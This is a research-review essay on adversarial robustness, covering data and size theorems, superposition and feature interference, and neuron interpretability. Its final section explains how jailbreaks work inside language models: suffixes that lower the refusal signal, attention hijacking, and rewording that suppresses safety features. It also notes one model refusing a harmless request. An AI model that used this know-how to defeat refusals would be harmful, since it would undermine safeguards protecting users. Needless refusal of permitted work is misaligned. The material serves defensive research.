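Robustness can also require more training data, even in a task where it doesn't reduce the accuracy that can be reached. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise σ in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error. Learning a robust classifier takes on the order of ε²√d examples for a budget ε, and they proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer.

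A robust classifier needs the extra examples because an attacker can exploit the learner's estimation errors. A learner with n examples estimates each coordinate of θ with an error of about σ/√n. On an ordinary input, the errors in thousands of coordinates mostly cancel. An attacker can push every coordinate so that the errors add up to about ε d σ/√n, compared with a useful signal of about d. The attack stays weaker than the signal only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

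For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, but the theorem's unknown constants prevent a direct estimate of how many images would be enough. The pattern also appears in real networks. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images. Its standard accuracy was about 87%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

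If poor generalisation causes part of the accuracy loss, fixing it should improve both standard and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised one robust network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy, so dropout recovered nearly half of the robust network's original 4.8-point shortfall. It helped much less on CIFAR-10.

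Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when every perturbed example has the right label. Suppose a linear model must learn two weights whose true values are 1 and 0. If the ordinary training data doesn't determine either weight, a learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. Adding a perturbed example that shows the weights sum to 1 makes the learner set both to 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further away, so error on ordinary inputs rises if their variance is more than three times as large along the second feature as along the first. With enough data to determine both weights, the problem would disappear.

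Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is to have an ordinary model label a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains robustly on this set and the original labelled data, which keeps its predictions close to the ordinary model's. For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that the robust model's standard error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error is equally low. They also tried the method on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

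| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images reduced the loss in standard accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6 and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. The theorem would allow the loss to vanish, but it applies to linear problems with unlimited unlabelled data, and this experiment used half a million images to train a classifier on photographs, which is not a linear problem.

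Evidence is mixed on whether more labelled data reduces the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this loss shrinks as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve standard accuracy when examples are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but starts to reduce it as they become plentiful. Neither trend shows what would happen with far more data than these datasets contain.

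### Paying with size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth functions need many parameters. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that produced it. A small L means that small perturbations have small effects. Let a model with N parameters fit n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level. Ignoring logarithmic and noise-dependent factors, the theorem gives

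L ≥ √(nd/N)

Fitting the examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all. The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, so the probability that a given smooth function matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) distinguishable functions, so N must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

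Bubeck and Sellke applied this to ImageNet, which has 14 million images. Assuming an effective dimension perhaps a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate, which they call highly speculative, depends heavily on the effective dimension. They also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the estimate to about 0.6 billion parameters, but they doubt that such measurements fit their setting.

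The theorem gives a size that is necessary for robustness but may not be sufficient. It also assumes isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant over most inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for more general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The requirement also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Stopping early kept the network robust on Nakkiran's black and white images.

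### How the gap has moved in practice

CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 has been the main test case since 2018.

| Work | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Standard accuracy, robust network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2018 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | About 100% | 93.7% | 73.7% |

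The last row uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is usually harder to withstand than the single attacks in the earlier work, so the table probably understates the progress. On unaltered images, the robust network of 2024 is more accurate than the ordinary network of 2018, but it is still about 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary networks of its own time.

The robust networks of 2020 and 2024 both used TRADES, a training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The paper divides robust error into ordinary mistakes and boundary errors, which occur when the network classifies an image correctly but an attack can change the classification. TRADES lets the trainer choose how much weight to give each part. With the data and network fixed, this choice still trades accuracy against robustness. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially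 Robust Deep Learning*, varied a similar setting on two networks, and more weight on robustness lowered standard accuracy in both.

Most recent progress has come from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one. They also trained networks of eight sizes on generated datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from these variables. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute is used in training. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time. These forecasts assume that training methods don't improve, and they extrapolate far beyond the team's largest runs.

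To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left no clear picture of the original class or had produced a convincing picture of another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The human estimate is based on only three people from one team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people.

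The invalid images count against the argument from separated classes. A budget of 8/255 is less than a third of the radius r estimated from the CIFAR-10 distances, so it should never turn one class into another. Yet the attacks sometimes changed the class convincingly enough to fool people. Some of the shortfall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a fault of the benchmark, which expects classifiers to give these images their old labels even though their class has changed. Removing those images still leaves a gap of about 17 points between the network and people.

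*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also concludes that networks remain far less robust than human vision. The researchers compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, all from 2024 or earlier, taken from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. For each class, they sampled images that a network labels with more than 90% confidence and measured how many dimensions those images vary along. Real photographs of a class vary along about 10 dimensions. The images sampled from an ordinary network varied along about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, and most of them looked like noise. For the most robust networks, the number was about 250.

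If almost every dimension of the image space leads to every class, there is no short list of exploitable directions to delete. A robust network would have to stop responding to most of the space, which is a much larger change than ablating a few directions. But Salvatore and colleagues created each sample by adjusting random noise until the network was confident. If a network needs only a small adjustment, its samples will be nearly as varied as the noise. The number of dimensions therefore partly measures how easily the network is fooled, and its correlation with robust accuracy doesn't show which causes which.

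They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions on a very large dataset. Images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did images matched to a string of random letters. Large-scale training on images and language therefore does not produce robustness by itself. CLIP wasn't trained on adversarial perturbations, so the result can't show how much they would help at that scale.

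### What carries over to language models

All these results assume that an attacker makes only small changes that leave the right answer unchanged, but jailbreaks are not limited in this way. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) adds that the framework from vision is hard to transfer to language models because text consists of discrete tokens and the models produce their answers step by step. The thesis proves a limit on vulnerability to small input changes for models with a fixed set of possible decisions, but it relies on an empirical model for attacks that are not restricted to small changes.

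The separation argument in its present form doesn't apply to text. It needs a distance measure that separates requests that should get different answers, but changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while a complete paraphrase may leave the right answer unchanged. Latent adversarial training uses distance between activations instead and limits the size of the perturbation, but nothing guarantees that all activations within the limit should lead to the same answer.

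Robust language models may well also need more data and more parameters, but the formulas don't show how much more. Both theorems concern inputs that vary continuously in d dimensions, and it is unclear what d should be for a prompt. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to have a similar problem to image classifiers, with a vast number of nonsense sequences leading to any given next token, but they leave this to future work. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if robustness remains unsolved even for small photographs, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical. Their scaling formulas come from one kind of image classifier on one dataset, so they give little idea of how much data or how large a model this would require.

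The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is easiest to apply to refusal, the choice between answering a request and declining it. Suppose a model classifies requests partly by their content and partly by many weak cues, such as tone and phrasing, that an attacker can freely rewrite. If content alone is sometimes misleading, the cues improve decisions on ordinary requests but also make jailbreaks possible. A model that stopped using them would make more mistakes on ordinary requests, including over-refusals. The theorem does not imply that the model would get worse at mathematics or programming, because it relates standard and robust accuracy on the same decision. Making refusal robust would damage those other abilities only if they depended on some of the same directions inside the network.

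## Why would useful and exploitable directions overlap?

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that a layer has too few dimensions. A layer with d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features there has to let some of them overlap. This overlap, called superposition, allows the network to do more, but it also lets an attacker disturb one feature by changing others. If most exploitable directions arise this way, a defender can't remove them without losing some useful capability. Other research attributes the weakness to by-products of training that the network doesn't need, and removing those could leave useful capability almost intact.

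### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. In one example, five features of differing importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

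The directions from the centre of a regular pentagon to two neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. The network can filter this out by subtracting a small threshold and setting anything negative to zero. The filter fails when both of a feature's neighbours are present, because the false signal then reaches 0.62. But if each feature occurs independently in 10% of inputs, two given neighbours occur together in only 1%. The network therefore gains three features and makes only rare mistakes, but an attacker can deliberately create inputs that contain both neighbours.

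The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a larger network can represent far more features while keeping the overlap between any two of them small.

### How small overlaps add up

Let feature i have strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one. With M features, the activation is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

A later layer that reads feature j by projection gets

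vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every i except j

The reading for feature j is its own strength plus the strength of every other feature, weighted by that feature's overlap with j. On ordinary inputs the other features add little to the reading, because most of them are absent and the contributions of the rest partly cancel.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker changes each of them by 0.05, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. Each change shifts the reading of feature j by only 0.005, but together they shift it by 0.5, half the reading that feature j would give at strength 1. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by about 0.05.

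How much the overlaps help an attacker depends on the budget. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05, the largest possible shift is 0.05 without overlaps and 0.55 with them. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the advantage is much smaller. The 100 nudges have a combined length of 0.5, and an attacker who spent all of that on feature j would also shift the reading by 0.5. The best mixture of the two shifts it by 0.71. In general, the overlaps multiply the largest shift by

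√(1 + Σ (vⱼ·vᵢ)²)

If M features point evenly in all directions of a d-dimensional space, this factor is √(M/d). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is about 2.2.

Ablation doesn't help against this kind of attack. The attack does its damage by moving the activation along vⱼ, the direction the later layer also uses to read feature j. Deleting vⱼ would stop the attack by deleting the feature, and deleting the directions of the other 100 features would remove those features too.

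### Tests in small networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability or the reverse by changing each in turn. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They first varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, because sparser features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose as superposition did. They then trained networks adversarially at the same levels of sparsity, which lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice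 as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

The first experiment changed the inputs along with the superposition, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should have hidden the effect rather than created it. The second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained at the same sparsity.

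The arrangement of the features also mattered. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. A defender may therefore be able to gain some robustness by rearranging features without dropping any.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which the right answer is known after any change to the input. Each input lists evidence for several classes. The network compresses this list into a few dimensions, then has to name the class with the most total evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. They then measured robust accuracy with different numbers of classes per dimension.

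| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy fell steeply as more classes shared the same dimensions. Some of that fall may be because choosing among 20 classes is harder than choosing among five. At the same number of classes per dimension, the wider network was more robust, except when there was one class per dimension.

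Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best possible attack from the overlaps. The attacks they found by following the network's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks that overlaps cause the weakness. The network is linear, and the predicted attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so a gradient-based attack should resemble it whether or not overlaps are the cause.

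Their results on transfer are more informative. When features occurred independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and an attack made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When features tended to occur in pairs, the rate was 33%. When a pattern of co-occurrence connected all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. If the data determines which features overlap, training a new network on the same data will reproduce the same weakness.

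### What adversarial training gives up

Adversarial training left the toy networks with fewer features per dimension. To study which features are lost, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built a dataset in which the vulnerable features were known in advance. It had 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak features, with values multiplied by 0.2 so that a small perturbation could overwrite them. The network had 20 dimensions, as in Gorton and Lewis's experiments.

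Elimadi trained networks at four levels of sparsity. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100 features, so adversarial training removed features that the network had room for and would otherwise have used.

However, Elimadi chose the four levels because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. The network also lost little by dropping the weak features, since all 70 together carried about 0.3% of the squared signal it had to reconstruct. The attack budget was roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature could take. In a photograph, many fragile features may add up to a useful signal, as Goh found for trucks and frogs, and losing those would hurt performance more.

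If overlaps among useful features cause the weakness, removing it completely requires the network to represent fewer features or use more dimensions. Elhage and colleagues drew the same conclusion and predicted that robust models would perform worse because they represent less. The lost features would probably be mostly rare ones, since superposition makes room for those, and a benchmark of common abilities could easily miss the loss.

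Adding dimensions would avoid that loss but require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also implies that a larger network is needed, for different reasons. But scaling up alone may not be enough. Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger language models also represent more features, so those features may be just as crowded as in smaller models.

To eliminate superposition from their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues had to train them against attacks with 80% of the input's norm. Adversarial training usually uses much smaller attacks, so it would leave a network with some of its overlaps and some of its vulnerability.

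### Do overlaps explain attacks on real classifiers?

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from an ordinary ResNet18 image classifier and from versions that Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially with increasing budgets. A sparse autoencoder should reconstruct activations more accurately when fewer features overlap. With the same number of active features, reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions are also easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlap.

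If an attack works by nudging many features at once, it should make more of them active. In the last part of the network, a strong attack that took many small steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the explanation well, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might use extra features to describe any unusual activation.

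Stevinson and colleagues tested the account on vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. Most attacks that changed the prediction from one class to another also changed the scores of other classes. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

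But widening the last layer barely improved robustness. Under attacks of up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% in the narrowest network and 13.8% in the widest, while standard accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. A wide enough last layer changed the form of the attacks but did not stop them. The remaining weakness may come from overlaps in earlier layers or from something else.

The toy experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues stress that they don't show it is necessary. The experiments also don't show how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition explains. Gorton and Lewis wanted to change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, but had no method for doing so.

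### Small impurities in the weights

Useful features can also become exploitable when there are enough dimensions for their directions not to overlap. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies a two-layer network whose inputs each combine a few features from a long list. The features' directions are all perpendicular, but the network still becomes vulnerable because ordinary training leaves a small impurity in its neurons' weights.

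A neuron here is a hidden unit that takes the dot product of its weights with the input and passes on the result only if it is large enough. Suppose there are d features, of which about k are present in any one input. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, after ordinary training, the weights of a typical neuron that has learned feature j look roughly like this:

weights ≈ (direction of feature j) + (k/d) × (sum of all the other directions)

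This leaves out constant factors and the sign with which each feature contributes to the label. With 10,000 features and 25 present at a time, the neuron's weight on each unrelated feature is 0.0025. An ordinary input of length 1 contains 25 features at a strength of about 0.2 each, with random signs, so the impurity typically changes the neuron's reading by about 0.0025. An attacker can instead spread a change of length 1 evenly over all 10,000 features, with signs chosen so that their effects add up. This shifts the reading by 0.25, 100 times as much. Thousands of neurons have similar impurities, so a much shorter change is enough to alter the network's answer.

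Ordinary training creates the impurity because the sum of all the features correlates with the label on average, so each training step adds a little of that sum to the weights. The impurity barely affects the output on ordinary inputs, so ordinary training doesn't remove it. Adversarial training does, and Allen-Zhu and Li proved that in their setting the network then reaches nearly perfect standard and robust accuracy, even though its weights change very little. With ordinary training, robust accuracy stays close to zero however much data there is.

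Like interference, the impurity adds a sum of small contributions from other features to the reading of feature j. If there are no more features than dimensions, and no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others, a layer can eliminate this sum by reading each feature with a vector perpendicular to the directions of all the others. Cleaning the weights then removes little or no useful capability. With more features than dimensions, no set of reading vectors can do this for every feature, so some interference has to remain.

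Allen-Zhu and Li found some signs of purification in real networks. They compared the weights of neurons in image classifiers before and after adversarial training, and for most neurons the cosine between the two was high, with 0.8 as an illustrative threshold. A cosine of 0.8 still allows a considerable change, since 36% of the squared length of the new weights is then orthogonal to the old weights. They also took a ResNet-34 network with 93.9% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and continued training it against different attacks, which substantially reduced that accuracy.

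| Attack used in training | Standard accuracy afterwards | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4/255 per pixel value | 83.9% | 61.9% |
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| Euclidean length up to 1 | 65.5% | 42.2% |

Later training methods lose much less accuracy, so the table overstates the unavoidable loss. But if small impurities were the only problem, even a simple method should have come closer to the original 93.9%.

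### Directions that the data never use

A network can also be sensitive to directions in which its training data does not vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) considers d-dimensional inputs that all lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions. Training starts from random weights and changes them only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting values.

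These leftover weights have no effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them. Melamed and colleagues proved that, if enough dimensions are unused, an attacker can change the network's answer on any input by shifting the input along a single direction perpendicular to the data. The attacker needs to adjust only the size of the shift, which can be far smaller than the input.

Projecting the unused dimensions out of the input removes this weakness without affecting performance on ordinary data, because it leaves every ordinary input unchanged. Melamed and colleagues instead shrank the leftover weights, either by starting training from smaller random values or by adding a penalty on large weights, which gradually reduces any weight that fitting the data doesn't maintain.

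One experiment tested smaller starting values on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller values, an attacker needed larger perturbations, whether limited to the unused directions or free to use any direction. Smaller values had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions that the digits used.

Few directions in real images have no variation at all, but most have very little. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 axes account for 95% of the variation. Goh's useful but fragile features came from axes with little variation, so discarding every such axis would remove some useful information along with the weakness.

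Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can remove unused directions, but it may also push useful features closer together. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay, the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the class overlaps and the side effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

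An input can also be unlike any ordinary data because it combines familiar directions in an unusual way. The 100 nudged features in the earlier calculation all occur in ordinary inputs, but never in that combination. Projecting out the directions that are absent from ordinary data therefore doesn't block such combinations.

### Are single neurons already clean?

The case for unavoidable overlap assumes that real networks are crowded. Part of the evidence was neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread these cases. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new explanation is that the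 InceptionV1 neuron detects a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts.

Cammarata also found that changing InceptionV1's architecture, but not its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost zero to 99–100%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch.

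Two further pieces of research suggest the same. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. One of its authors, Owen Lewis, also wrote the superposition paper with Gorton. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarises similar findings from the first part of that research at Anthropic. A neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and neurons in different layers write in roughly the same set of directions. However, individual facts are distributed over many neurons.

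If each neuron has such a clear job, researchers may find it easier to identify what an attack changes, but the exploitable directions could still overlap with the useful ones. Every neuron adds its output to the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. The vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained have 12 layers of 1,536 neurons, so 18,432 neurons write to 384 dimensions, and their output directions can't all be perpendicular.

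We can also infer little about a neuron's small responses from its main role, and an attacker can add up many of them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a neuron has one obvious role and a weight of only 0.0025 on each unrelated feature, yet the network is easy to fool. Descriptions based on strong activations would probably omit these small weights.

The V-shape explanation may even mean that a defender can remove less without harming the network. If the neuron detects a shape that cats and cars both have, the overlap is part of how the network recognises them. An attacker who adds a faint V shape could affect both classes, and deleting the neuron could make the network worse at both. If the neuron had instead combined cats and cars arbitrarily, a larger network could have separated them without losing anything.

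Interference also depends on how many neurons are active at once. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer of one language model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. More active neurons add more terms to the interference sum, although the larger models also have more dimensions to spread them over.

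A more direct test would be to attack InceptionV1 with and without Cammarata's architectural changes, which made the last layer much easier to interpret without changing the network's size or training data. Comparing the results would show whether more interpretable neurons make the network more robust. This would be close to the experiment that Gorton and Lewis could not run.

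## What do jailbreaks act on inside a language model?

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Whether a defender could remove what the jailbreak exploits depends on which parts of the model it affects and what else those parts do.

### Two gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attributed jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, the first of which they called competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two objectives conflict with the third. One such attack surrounded the harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that were hard to reconcile with a refusal. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the test requests under this attack, and to none when Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions.

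They argue that a larger model or more data won't remove this conflict, because it is part of the training objective. The method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. The same training that teaches the model to refuse therefore also pulls it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may be able to follow instructions written in a form it never learned to refuse. An attack that encoded its requests succeeded on 34% of them with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the weaker model usually couldn't understand the encoded text.

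A defender could close this gap by making the model less able to read encoded text, or by teaching it to refuse harmful requests written that way. Wei and colleagues favour the second approach and argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But training against one kind of attack can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, but it also refused a harmless request framed the same way. It was still vulnerable to other attacks. For each of 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked.

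Wei and colleagues could test their explanations only by prompting the models and reading the responses, because the weights of GPT-4 and Claude are not public. Researchers working with open models have since measured how different attacks change the activations.

### Lowering the refusal signal

Some attacks append a string of apparently meaningless text discovered by automated search. Arditi and colleagues found that these attacks suppress the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that activations align much less with this direction on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful ones.

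An adversarial suffix found for one request often works on others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used this transfer to study what makes a suffix effective. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models and tested them across 100 harmful requests. Suffixes that pushed activations further against the refusal direction transferred more often. Requests that only weakly activated this direction without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. Shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and their effect varied between models.

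On every model, similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in suffix transfer between them. Transfer depended instead on how far the model was from answering the request without the suffix, and on how strongly the suffix pushed the model toward answering.

### Drawing attention away from the request

A suffix can lower the refusal signal only if information from it reaches the place where the model forms that signal. Transformers use attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this flow of information in suffix attacks, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. For 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time.

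The attacks depended on the few formatting tokens that separate the user's text from the model's answer. Blocking the flow of information to those tokens made nearly every attack fail. Copying the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed.

Normally these tokens gather information from the whole request. Under a successful attack, the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output in some layers, and the harmful instruction contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate this output more, with a correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer. The model's response is therefore determined with little information about what the user asked.

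Ben-Tov and colleagues turned this into a defence that needs no training. It takes the contributions that attention carries from the user's text to the formatting tokens and reduces the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. It does this on every prompt, harmful or not.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions), before and after | MMLU, before and after |
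|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Damping extreme attention lowers the score on either test by about two points or less. A transformer needs attention to work, but these attacks rely on it so heavily that damping the extremes disrupts them much more than it disrupts ordinary prompts. However, the suffixes in the test were made for undefended models. An attacker who knew about the damping might find a suffix that spreads its influence over more tokens, and attacks that disguise the request itself may not need to dominate attention.

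### Holding down safety features

Other attacks leave the request readable but change its framing, for example by presenting it as fiction or technical documentation. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) examined how such rewriting affects individual features. They used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and describe the computation of part of a layer using a few active features. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt activates them, and others because different features suppress them. Swain and Dutta suspected that jailbreaks cause safety features to be suppressed by other features.

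They first looked for features that refusal depends on. In each of five models, they chose 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones and set them to zero one at a time. For 78% to 100% of these features, depending on the model, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. One changed refusal is weak evidence that refusal depends on a feature, but setting the strongest single feature to zero produced a harmful answer in 82.5% of trials.

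Then they had an automated attacker reword refused requests until the model complied, and compared ten features in each of three chat models before and after the rewording. Twenty of the 30 features became less active. In 19 of those 20, suppression from other features had increased. In the most extreme case, the activation of a feature in Qwen3-1.7B fell from 59.6 to 11.9 as the suppression on it quadrupled.

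To test whether suppression was a cause, they multiplied the activity of the suppressing features by eight without changing the prompt. The safety features' activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Doing the same to randomly chosen active features changed only 5% of refusals.

When Swain and Dutta did the reverse and restored a silenced feature to its former strength on a jailbroken prompt, the model usually still complied. They infer that refusal depends on a distributed set of features. Losing one feature can be enough to break refusal, but an attack silences several together, so restoring one seldom repairs it.

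Attacks do not always suppress the feature that matters most for refusal. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature whose removal broke the most refusals became 16% more active under attack. It is also unclear how these features relate to the single refusal direction. In Gemma 2 2B, their outputs tended to point slightly towards it, while in Qwen3-8B, the outputs of the features that jailbreaks suppressed most pointed away from it.

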